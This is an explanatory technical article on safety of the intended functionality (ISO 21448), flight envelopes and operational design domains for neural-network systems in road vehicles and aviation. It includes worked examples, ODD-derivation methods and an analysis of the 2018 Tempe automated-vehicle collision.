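# Safe operating envelopes for neural networks: SOTIF and its aviation counterparts

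## Hazards without a fault, and the idea of an operating envelope

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is a branch of road-vehicle safety engineering that deals with harm from systems in which nothing has broken. The sensors, chips and software all work as designed, but the vehicle still does something dangerous. The International Organization for Standardization wrote the field's standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), for functions that must interpret their surroundings through sensors and complex processing, from emergency braking to full self-driving. Carmakers now build much of that processing out of neural networks.

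An operating envelope is a bounded range of conditions within which someone claims a system operates safely. Pilots and aircraft designers have used flight envelopes for generations. The equivalent for automated road vehicles is the operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system should function. It is much less clear whether a neural network can have an envelope in the same sense, mostly because of how the network acquires its behaviour.

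### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead of it. A corrupted memory cell may have produced a braking command that no designer intended. Or, in an example ISO gives, the software may have mistaken a road sign for a vehicle, and the brakes then responded as specified. The hazard to the driver behind is the same in both cases, but they are different engineering problems, and ISO has a separate standard for each.

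The older standard, ISO 26262, was published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. They grade each one by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the injury could happen, and how easily a typical driver could prevent it. The safety grades run from A to D, and a potentially fatal hazard that can arise in most driving and that the driver can hardly control gets a D and the most rigorous development. Engineers then choose countermeasures, such as duplicate components, self-tests and stricter code review. This whole process measures the system against what its designers meant it to do, and the ISO 26262 series, in ISO's words, "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

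ISO 21448 exists because that assumption can fail. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign it omits, or a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either may be present in a vehicle for years without causing harm until some circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. ISO defines unreasonable risk by what society judges unacceptable in a given context, so the goal is not zero risk.

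ISO distinguishes insufficiencies from faults because they require different measures. It concedes that insufficiencies could also be read as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers, since systematic faults are design mistakes and so is a specification that omits a road sign. In the braking example, a second, identical computer protects against a failed chip but doesn't help with the road sign, because both computers run the same software and make the same mistake. A better sensor, a different algorithm, a restriction on where the function may operate, or a large amount of testing in the right places would help.

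ISO first published on the subject in January 2019, in a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than an international standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) ran to 54 pages and concentrated on emergency-intervention systems and on Levels 1 and 2 of the industry's scale of driving automation, where a human driver still watches the road. Developers could also consider it for higher levels, though additional measures might be necessary. ISO put a draft of the full standard to a vote between January and April 2021 (ISO, 2021) and published the standard, which it lists at 181 pages, in June 2022.

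The 2022 edition covers Levels 1 to 5. This is a substantial extension because an alert driver can catch the system's errors at Level 2, while the system has to deal with them itself within a limited set of conditions at Level 4 and under any conditions at Level 5. The other main addition is a clause on the operation phase, after customers have started to use the function. The 2019 document stopped at validation, so it did not formally cover insufficiencies discovered only in traffic.

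ISO 21448 has covered machine learning from the start, though briefly. The 2019 version had an annex of about two pages on the implications of off-line training, and the 2021 draft had a machine learning section of about six pages. The introduction to the 2022 edition lists three sources of trouble as particularly relevant to machine learning: failure to perceive the environment correctly, lack of robustness to varying inputs, and unexpected decisions. Its table of responsibilities assigns the insufficiencies of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448. ISO marked this edition for revision in October 2025, and by July 2026 the second edition had reached the working-draft stage with the stated scope unchanged.

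That scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a hands-free Level 2 assistant steers, or switching on a motorway function in a city street. It also includes remote operators if their instructions can affect the vehicle's decisions. The standard excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, cybersecurity threats, direct hazards of the technology such as eye damage from a laser sensor, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. It is also not meant for existing functions, such as airbags and stability control, that engineers already have well-trusted methods to verify.

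ISO 21448 excludes attacks and abuse, so it separates causes by intent rather than by mechanism. If a camera misreads a sign because weather has worn it, that is a SOTIF problem. If somebody painted the sign to fool the camera, it is arguably a security problem under another standard, although the weakness in the software may be the same. Compliance with ISO 21448 alone therefore leaves a gap in a safety argument about a neural network.

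### The flight envelope

Aircraft designers had to define the conditions in which a machine is safe long before cars had cameras. They usually show these conditions as a region on a diagram with airspeed on the horizontal axis and load factor on the vertical axis. Load factor is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight, in units of g. Level flight is 1 g, and a level turn at 60 degrees of bank is 2 g. The safe region has a curved edge at low speed, where the wing stalls; flat edges at the top and bottom, where the structure reaches its permitted load; and a maximum speed on the right.

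The top edge depends partly on how the aircraft is meant to be used. According to the pilot's handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the greatest loads a pilot could possibly impose are much too high for efficient design, so designers work from the highest loads they expect in normal operation. The limit load for a light aircraft in the "normal" category is 3.8 g upwards and 1.52 g downwards; for an aerobatic one it is 6 g and 3 g. The structure must carry the limit load without damage and 1.5 times that load without failing, though parts may bend at the higher load.

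The curved edge comes from physics. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and just short of that angle it produces the most lift it can. This maximum grows with the square of the airspeed. Take an aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight, which means that at 50 knots its maximum lift just equals its weight. At a speed V its maximum lift is (V/50)² times its weight, and that number is the highest load factor n it can reach. Turned round, the equation gives the stall speed under load:

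V = 50 × √n knots

The aircraft stalls at about 71 knots at 2 g and at 100 knots at 4 g, twice the stall speed the pilot has in mind. This is how pilots stall in steep turns near the ground at speeds that seemed safe.

The stall curve meets the structural limit of 3.8 g at about 97 knots, which is the 50-knot stall speed multiplied by the square root of 3.8 (about 1.95). This corner of the diagram marks the manoeuvring speed. A pilot who pulls back too hard below this speed stalls the wing before the load reaches 3.8 g. At higher speeds, the load can exceed 3.8 g before the wing stalls. At 120 knots, a full pull could reach (120/50)² = 5.76 g, just above the 5.7 g (1.5 × 3.8) that the structure must withstand without breaking.

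Regulators use the same formula. For large transport aircraft, eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* requires the design manoeuvring speed to be at least the stall speed times √n, and designers must calculate it for the weight and altitude in question. When our aircraft is a fifth lighter, it stalls at about 45 knots and its manoeuvring speed drops to about 87 knots. A companion rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1507 Maneuvering speed*, forbids an operating manoeuvring speed above the design value, so the design value also limits the pilot.

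This kind of claim is strong because it covers the whole envelope. An older US rule for small aircraft, in *14 C.F.R. Subpart C—Structure*, required manufacturers to show adequate strength at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or within the boundary. Test pilots cannot fly every combination, but they don't need to, because the equations that hold at the tested points also hold between them. Flight tests confirm a boundary that the designers have already calculated.

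Even so, the boundary holds only under assumptions that pilots have misread. Manoeuvring speed protects against one full movement of one control, about one axis, in smooth air. The FAA warns that rapid alternating control movements can break an aircraft at any speed. Yet according to Plane & Pilot's *Understanding Maneuvering Speed*, instructors traditionally taught that the limit protected against swinging the controls from one extreme to the other. The figure on the diagram was correct for the way test pilots check it, with a rapid control movement in smooth air, but pilots assumed it covered more.

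How much a boundary moves also depends on the variable used to describe it. Student pilots learn to avoid a stall by watching their airspeed, but the published stall speed is valid only at one weight, in coordinated flight, at 1 g. The angle at which the wing meets the air is a much better guide, because for a given configuration the wing always stalls at the same angle, whatever the weight, bank, temperature or altitude. Ice can reduce this angle by disturbing the flow, and the FAA puts the loss of lift from 0.8 millimetres of ice on the upper surface at 25 per cent. However, engineers understand why ice has this effect and know what to measure.

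### A function fitted to examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. An image goes in as a list of pixel values, and out comes, say, a probability that there is a pedestrian in view. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Developers collect examples, pair each input x with the correct answer y, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the parameters θ until the average error over the N examples is small:

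minimise (1/N) × Σ error( f(x; θ), y )

The training data therefore fill much of the role that a written specification fills elsewhere. If the data include very few people with umbrellas, the training loss barely depends on how the network responds to them, and that response is a by-product of fitting the other examples. The response may be good, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee it. This also blurs ISO's distinction between two kinds of insufficiency, since the shortage of umbrellas could about equally well be called a gap in the specification or a limit of performance.

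Good performance on new inputs is called generalisation, and developers estimate it with examples that they have kept out of training. If a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 such test images, its error rate is about 1 per cent, and statistical uncertainty puts the true figure between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. This estimate is reliable only if the images the network processes in use come from the same sort of source, in the same proportions, as the test images. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 images showed rain at night, and the network failed on 25 of them. The overall error rate would still be 1 per cent, but the network would fail half the time on rainy nights. If the test set had contained no such images, the test would have provided no direct evidence about rainy nights.

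An engineer who has measured a wing's maximum lift at 60 and 80 knots can calculate it at 70, because one equation covers all three speeds. Developers have no comparable equation for predicting whether a network that classifies two photographs correctly will also classify a third that looks to a person like something in between. Networks do generalise, often very well, but developers observe this for a particular network on particular data rather than deriving it, so they cannot derive where it stops. Researchers can prove some properties of particular networks for inputs very close to particular examples, but these proofs fall far short of establishing the limits within which a pedestrian detector works.

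The number of variables makes the search harder. The flight diagram has two axes, and ten test values on each make 100 combinations. With twenty axes, the same plan needs 10²⁰, and a single frame from a one-megapixel colour camera consists of three million numbers. To keep the search manageable, engineers describe conditions in human terms such as rain, glare, distance or time of day. Like airspeed as a predictor of stall, these descriptions may be useful in ordinary conditions but misleading when something else has changed. Nobody has an equivalent of the wing's critical angle for a perception network, a single measurable quantity whose value at the boundary stays the same.

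A pilot can find the edge of an aircraft's envelope on a diagram. At the edge, either the wing stalls or the structure starts to use up its reserve of strength. Instruments show how close the aircraft is to the edge, and on some aircraft flight computers automatically keep it inside. Anyone who claims an envelope for a neural network has to establish the same things with much less help. They have to say where the boundary is, even though neither an equation nor the training procedure supplies one. They have to say whether accuracy falls gradually at the boundary or the network gives a confident wrong answer. They also need a way to tell when the system has crossed the boundary, because a network returns an output for every input of the right size, including those outside the envelope.

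## How the permitted operating conditions are written down

The envelope of an automated vehicle is called its operational design domain (ODD), and it starts as a document. ISO 21448 defines the ODD as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". The concept comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International also sets out the levels of driving automation. *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (Birch, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) quotes SAE's 2018 wording, which covers a system "or feature thereof". One car can therefore have several ODDs, such as one for its motorway assistant and another for its parking function. SAE's examples of conditions include weather, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

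In a note to its definition, ISO explains that "designed" means "specified", so listing rain at night in the ODD does not show that the system can handle it. If the pedestrian detector misses half the people on rainy nights, those nights stay in the ODD until someone edits the document. Developers must measure separately where the detector stops working. ISO also notes that the conditions can concern the vehicle itself, including its speed, its computing capabilities and what its sensors can perceive. If the specification requires a clear camera view, a stationary car can leave its ODD when ice forms on the lens.

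In ISO's table of automation levels, Levels 1 to 4 have a limited ODD and Level 5 has an unlimited one. At Level 5, testers have no ODD boundary to look for, and developers can't excuse a failure by saying that the car was outside its ODD. They also lose one of the easiest remedies for a weakness, which is to stop offering the function in conditions where it works badly.

At the lower levels, developers have to plan for vehicles that leave the ODD. Birch and colleagues, writing for MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidelines for vehicle software, build a safety argument around whether the vehicle is inside the ODD and whether the function is active. Their example is a "Traffic Jam Drive" function that works on a highway, in clear weather, behind another vehicle. If visibility suddenly drops while the function is active, it is controlling the car outside its specified conditions, but switching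 it off at once could be even more dangerous if the driver isn't ready. The developers need to show that the function detects in time that the vehicle has left the ODD, and then either hands over to an alert driver or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop.

Birch and colleagues also want evidence that the function itself never takes the car out of the ODD, for example by steering off the highway, and that it won't regularly hand back control because of predictable changes in the weather. An ODD that excluded even light rain would fail the second requirement. If a driver switches a function on outside the ODD given in the user manual, ISO classes this as direct misuse, whether or not the car has a positioning system that would have prevented it.

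### Ranges and relations

An ODD has two parts, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the taxonomy and the ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, and their permitted ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters are related, such as how a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed.

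The flight envelope shows why an ODD needs both a taxonomy and relations between its parameters. For the light aircraft that stalls at 50 knots, the taxonomy alone would give a rectangle on the diagram, with airspeed up to some maximum and load factor between −1.52 and 3.8. A 3 g turn at 60 knots lies inside that rectangle, but at that speed the wing can produce at most (60/50)² = 1.44 g, so the aircraft would stall before reaching 3 g. The relation n ≤ (V/50)² removes this corner of the rectangle. Separate limits on speed and load factor could remove it only by also excluding safe conditions.

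For road vehicles, the British Standards Institution published a vocabulary for ODDs in 2020, as BSI PAS 1883, and ISO followed in 2023 with ISO 34503. Both arrange the conditions under three headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. An extract in that style, for an invented traffic-jam function, could look like this:

| Heading | Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
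|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Motorway with a central barrier | All other roads |
| Scenery | Structures | Bridges | Tunnels, toll plazas, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | 0 to 4 mm per hour | More than 4 mm per hour |
| Environmental conditions | Visibility | 200 m or more | Less than 200 m |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight | Night, dawn and dusk |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Another vehicle ahead in the lane | Empty lane ahead |
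| Dynamic elements | Own speed | 0 to 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h |
| Relation | Speed in rain | At most 40 km/h if rainfall exceeds 2 mm per hour | Faster than that |

Everything except the last row is taxonomy. The table also leaves open whether something it doesn't list, such as a loose horse on the motorway, is inside the ODD. If the ODD permits whatever it doesn't exclude, the horse is inside, and the developers have to argue that the car can deal with horses. If the ODD excludes whatever it doesn't list, the horse is outside, and the car has to recognise that something unlisted has appeared. The second reading, though it looks more cautious, relies on a perception system to notice something that its training data may never have included.

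Tables are convenient for people, but software tools need a stricter format. ASAM, a standards association whose formats carmakers use in testing and simulation, has published OpenODD, which stores an ODD as structured text that a program can read. Researchers have also represented ODDs as flat-sided regions in a space with one axis per parameter. Such regions are easy to compute with, but Christensen and colleagues point out that they can't represent non-linear relations, and the stall curve is non-linear.

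### The domain of an aircraft and the domain of a component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the operational design domain (ODD) from the car industry and broadened it. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's definition is similar to SAE's but applies to any AI-based system and to the "constituent" within it, the part that contains the machine-learning model. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and keeps the term ODD for the constituent's conditions. A landing aid's operational domain might specify certain airports in daylight, while the ODD of the network inside it has to describe the input that network will receive.

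Aircraft engineers have long experience of dividing requirements among subsystems, but Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, consider this step less well understood when the lower layer will contain machine learning. Developers also have little official help with it. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, write that EASA makes the two domains central to its approach but offers no further guidance on how to define them. They propose a tabular language for both domains.

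EASA is still turning its approach into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026, and on 10 September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, in which it explores the technical guidance ahead of the rules, and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", where there may be no human user present during the operation.

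EASA expects an applicant to provide evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask early where the boundaries of that domain lie and what the system should not be used for. Both questions are about a specification, so an applicant can answer them before training a network.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, are jointly writing the matching industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to address a gap in traceability. Reviewers can trace source code in conventional avionics back to a functional requirement, but nobody can trace an individual parameter of a trained model to something the aircraft needs, because the detailed design comes out of the training process. More of the safety argument therefore has to rest on requirements for the data and on the domain the data should cover.

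According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, the first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers also can't use it for functions more critical than level C. Aviation's most critical level is A, the reverse of the order for cars. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but in an annual report posted that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

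### A weight estimator and a runway detector

Two aviation projects show how much depends on a network's inputs. The first, reported in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), follows the draft of ED-324, which the paper describes as ongoing. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their weight, so operators rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and load. The team, mostly from Airbus Helicopters, trained a network to estimate the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power. The network receives 25 readings of each parameter at two per second, so each input has 350 numbers covering about 12 seconds.

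This ODD is close to a classical envelope. It starts from the helicopter's flight envelope and sets a lower and an upper bound for each of the 14 parameters. Software compares every reading with its bounds and attaches a flag to the output to show the rest of the system whether the estimate is valid.

The bounds can also be tighter than those of the flight envelope. Valot and colleagues allow developers to exclude regions where they have too little data or where the network performs badly, using rules that may combine several parameters. The specification then depends partly on the network, which makes the ODD a better guide to where the estimate is reliable. However, the crew gets no valid weight estimate in some conditions where the helicopter can still fly.

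Nobody has a formula for the helicopter's weight, so Valot and colleagues can't specify the right output for a given input. Instead, they require the mean error within the bounds to be below 3 per cent of maximum take-off weight. On 2,110 test samples it was 1.9 per cent. To allow for luck in the choice of samples, they redrew the test errors at random 10,000 times and found, with 99 per cent confidence, that the mean error was below 2 per cent. This estimate holds only if flights in service resemble the test flights.

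Their result for the arithmetic is stronger. They track the smallest and largest value each layer of the network can produce, and use these to prove that no input within the bounds will make an intermediate result overflow the computer's number format. Like a strength requirement for an airframe, this claim holds at every point of the envelope. But it covers only the calculation, so a numerically sound estimate can still be wrong by several hundred kilograms.

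Separate bounds also allow combinations of values that no helicopter produces, as the rectangle did on the flight diagram. Developers can add rules to exclude the combinations they think of. Valot and colleagues envisage a second model that detects unfamiliar inputs to catch the rest, but it would use unsupervised learning, which the draft standard doesn't yet cover.

In the other project, a network has to find the runway in camera images to help an aircraft land. Engineers describe a landing by its distance, glide path and weather, but none of these is an input to the network. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, therefore define one ODD for the system and another for the images. They translate the constraints of the system ODD into properties of the image ODD, then derive verifiable data requirements from those properties.

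Geometric limits can be translated into limits on the image using perspective. In images 2,000 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, an object of width w at distance d appears about 1,730 × w/d pixels across, so the near end of a 45-metre-wide runway is 26 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away. The angle of approach affects how tall the runway appears. If the runway is 3 kilometres long and the aircraft is descending towards its near end at the usual 3 degrees, the runway appears about 45 pixels tall from the same distance. On a 4-degree path it would be about 60. A program can therefore check a limit on the glide path by checking the shape of the runway in every labelled picture in a dataset.

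Weather is harder to translate into a check that a program can run. Fog reduces the contrast between the runway and the grass, but so do haze, a low sun and a dirty lens. A program can measure contrast and reject any image below some minimum, but some images taken in fog will pass and some taken without fog will be rejected. The developers therefore have to decide whether their claim is about images without fog or images with enough contrast.

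Even the geometric check can exclude much of a dataset. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a runway detector whose ODD is a cone-shaped approach region in daylight, without fog or other bad weather. It uses the same public dataset as Cappi and colleagues, a mixture of synthetic images and real footage assembled specifically for landing. The cone is one reasonable definition of a landing approach, yet only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64 per cent) lay inside it. The researchers removed the rest before training.

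### Fitting a boundary to recorded data

Experts can often name a sensible range for a single parameter, but defining how parameters relate to each other is much harder. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center consider some of these relations almost impossible to define in advance, for instance those that depend on the weather. In a paper first released in January 2026 and later revised, they propose deriving the ODD from records of actual operation.

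An obvious way to define the permitted conditions is to use the convex hull of the recorded points, which is the tightest boundary without dents that encloses them all, like a rubber band around nails in a board. However, the hull also includes everything between the points. If an aircraft has flown slowly at low altitude and fast at high altitude, the hull contains a diagonal band of intermediate conditions, even if no one has flown there. If the recorded conditions form a ring, the hull fills in the hole, which may be empty because those conditions are dangerous.

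Christensen and colleagues instead treat each recorded condition as an anchor point with a small zone of influence around it. With a single parameter x, the influence of an anchor at xᵢ is

αᵢ(x) = exp( −(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ² )

which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width σ. They then combine all the anchors into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x))

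The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all the anchors. The affinity is high if x is close to one anchor or moderately close to several, and never exceeds 1. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose there are anchors at 0 and 2, each with width 1. At x = 1, each anchor contributes exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so the affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.85. At x = 4, the nearer anchor contributes exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 and the other almost nothing, so the affinity is about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD runs from about −1.2 to 3.2, slightly past the data on either side, whereas the hull would stop at 0 and 2. If we move the second anchor from 2 to 6, the affinity halfway between the anchors, at x = 3, is only 0.02. The ODD then splits into two pieces, while the hull still covers everything from 0 to 6.

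The result depends on how wide the zones are. Christensen and colleagues calculate the width from the typical distance between neighbouring anchors, so that the zones bridge ordinary gaps in the data, and they give isolated anchors narrower zones. They also calculate the threshold, using records that developers hold back. Developers first decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to reject. If they choose 10 per cent and hold back 999 records, the threshold is the 100th-lowest affinity among those records. A new record then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, provided that it comes from the same source as the held-back records.

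This guarantee only limits the error of rejecting conditions that belong in the ODD. Accepting conditions that don't belong is more dangerous, and the protection against it is weaker. If developers have examples of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, the algorithm shrinks the most influential zones until the affinity at every one of those examples is below a set limit, but it can do nothing about bad conditions that aren't among the examples.

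The team tested the method on an experimental version of ACAS X, the next generation of the system that warns pilots of a collision with another aircraft. The records supplied 622,110 anchors for the system's vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal component. Earlier research had established the ODD for both, so the team could check the reconstruction against it, using a million test points for each component.

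With the threshold set for 10 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. Accepting every test point would have given 79 per cent for the vertical component and 74 per cent for the horizontal one. But the method recognised only 59 and 46 per cent of the valid points, respectively. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to large parts of the known ODD that contain no recorded states. The missed points would make up a smaller share of flying time, because half of the test points were spread evenly over the parameter ranges regardless of how often such states occur.

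A further experiment with the vertical component directly tested the objection to the convex hull. The team removed all records in which the two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach, then tested each method on points from the missing region. The convex hull accepted 55 per cent of them and the affinity method 4.2 per cent. When the team supplied the removed records as examples to exclude, the affinity method's rate fell to 0.55 per cent.

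These results are good, but they depend on a few parameters that instruments can measure, such as height difference and time to closest approach. In an artificial test with five parameters and 1,000 anchors, the method with a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86 per cent of the points outside the true region. Calculating the threshold from held-back data corrected most of this error. The artificial tests went up to twelve parameters, whereas a camera image has millions.

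More anchors would not solve the problem for images, because the method assumes that similar numbers represent similar conditions. If a camera shifts by a few pixels, many of the numbers in the image change although the scene is the same, and a distant pedestrian may change only a few dozen of them. To use the method for the runway detector, developers would first have to describe each image by a handful of measured quantities, such as distance, glide path and contrast. This is the translation that Cappi and colleagues perform, and the method could not account for any condition left out of the description.

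Christensen and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to expert judgement and as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. The method finds the conditions in which a system has operated, but the records alone don't show whether operating in them was wise. If crews regularly flew a risky approach while the recorders were running, the method includes that approach in the ODD and leaves out a safer one that nobody flew.

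## Triggering conditions and the limitations they expose

A car can be inside its ODD and still meet a situation that it handles dangerously. ISO 21448 contains a cause-and-effect model for tracing how such a situation leads to an injury. For the car that brakes on a motorway because its software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the chain looks like this:

| Link | Meaning | Road-sign example |
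|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition of the scenario that starts the reaction | Whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle |
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability | A classifier that is too inaccurate on such signs |
| Output insufficiency | An inadequate output from one element of the system | "Vehicle ahead", sent to the braking software |
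| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole vehicle then does | Hard braking on a clear road |
| Hazardous event | That behaviour in a situation where it can hurt someone | Another car is following closely |
| Harm | The injury itself | The driver behind can't stop in time |

ISO describes the triggering condition in this example only as the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. It could be dirt on the sign, the angle of the sun, or a bend that puts the sign straight ahead of the car. Developers need to know which it is before they can test for it or keep the car away from it.

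A perception error doesn't always cause harm. When a camera mistakes a large metal sign for a vehicle and the car brakes, the braking endangers nobody if the road behind is empty. If the braking software acts only when the radar also detects a vehicle, the camera's mistake has no effect by itself. ISO calls the camera's weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency because it produces hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness in another element. Requiring both sensors to agree gives poor protection if one circumstance can mislead both, as a large metal sign might, since it also reflects radar well.

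The classifier's weakness is a performance insufficiency, since its designers wanted it to tell signs from vehicles and it couldn't do so reliably. In one of ISO's examples of an insufficiency of specification, a cruise control follows the car in front too closely because its designers specified the following distance incompletely. The cruise control may measure and keep the specified distance perfectly, so a better sensor wouldn't help.

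Misuse by people in the car can be direct or indirect. Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a city, can help cause the hazardous behaviour, so ISO treats it as a potential triggering condition. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while supervising a Level 2 assistant, leaves nobody to correct the car's steering errors but doesn't cause them.

Some cars have a driver-facing camera to detect inattention. In another of ISO's examples, harm requires a condition that makes the car steer wrongly, an inattentive driver, and a further condition that prevents this camera from detecting the inattention. Developers can multiply the probabilities of these three only if they are independent. They may not be, because a low sun could dazzle the road-facing camera and also make the driver put on sunglasses, which hide the driver's eyes from the driver-facing camera.

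### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The car was also within the conditions Uber had specified, which allowed testing on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, in most weather and at any time of day. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

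ISO 21448 came later and applies to production cars, but its chain fits the case well. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, as the NTSB's timeline shows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
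| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the woman's earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted, the software assigned her the typical goal of that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Pedestrians outside a crosswalk had no assigned goal. If the software had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did, it could still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross.

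The delay used up the distance in which the car could have stopped. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase to 5 m/s³, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its limit. In that time, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) covers about 26 metres and slows to 15 metres per second. It needs another 15²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres to stop. At its original speed, the car would cover the total of 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough room to stop if the car had reacted at once.

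The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To guard against false alarms, Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, but the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

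In ISO's terms, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The design also had insufficiencies of specification: it made no allowance for jaywalking, discarded the motion history and ruled out hard braking once a crash was unavoidable. The resulting output insufficiency was a wrong predicted path, and the hazardous behaviour was a failure to brake.

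The operator's inattention corresponds to indirect misuse. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time on public roads looking down towards her phone, and looked down again from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings.

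Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the braking system's performance. It still suggests that triggering conditions are specific to each system, so the same pedestrian may activate a weakness in one car's software but not in another's. If developers retrain a network, its existing list of triggering conditions may no longer be accurate.

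Tempe also shows why the timing of errors matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that the standard lacks the concepts to describe sequences of errors, and propose working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the error patterns that could cause it. Suppose a car with Uber's braking limits can first detect a stopped vehicle at 80 metres. It needs 42 metres to stop, which leaves 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds, before it must brake. At ten images per second, a single missed detection is harmless, but about twenty in a row will cause a collision. An average error rate doesn't distinguish isolated misses from consecutive ones.

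### How developers look for triggering conditions

Developers can begin with the hazardous behaviour. In guide-word analysis, they apply words such as "no", "less" and "more" to an intended action, such as braking for a stationary vehicle. This quickly produces a list including no braking, too little braking and too much braking, but it doesn't identify their causes.

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, with the driver as one of the controllers. They work out when it would be dangerous for each command to be missing, unnecessary, mistimed or of the wrong duration, and then look for causes. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes an analysis that produced 103 causal scenarios, only 55 of which were possibly related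 to triggering conditions. The analysts removed the others mainly because they involved faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

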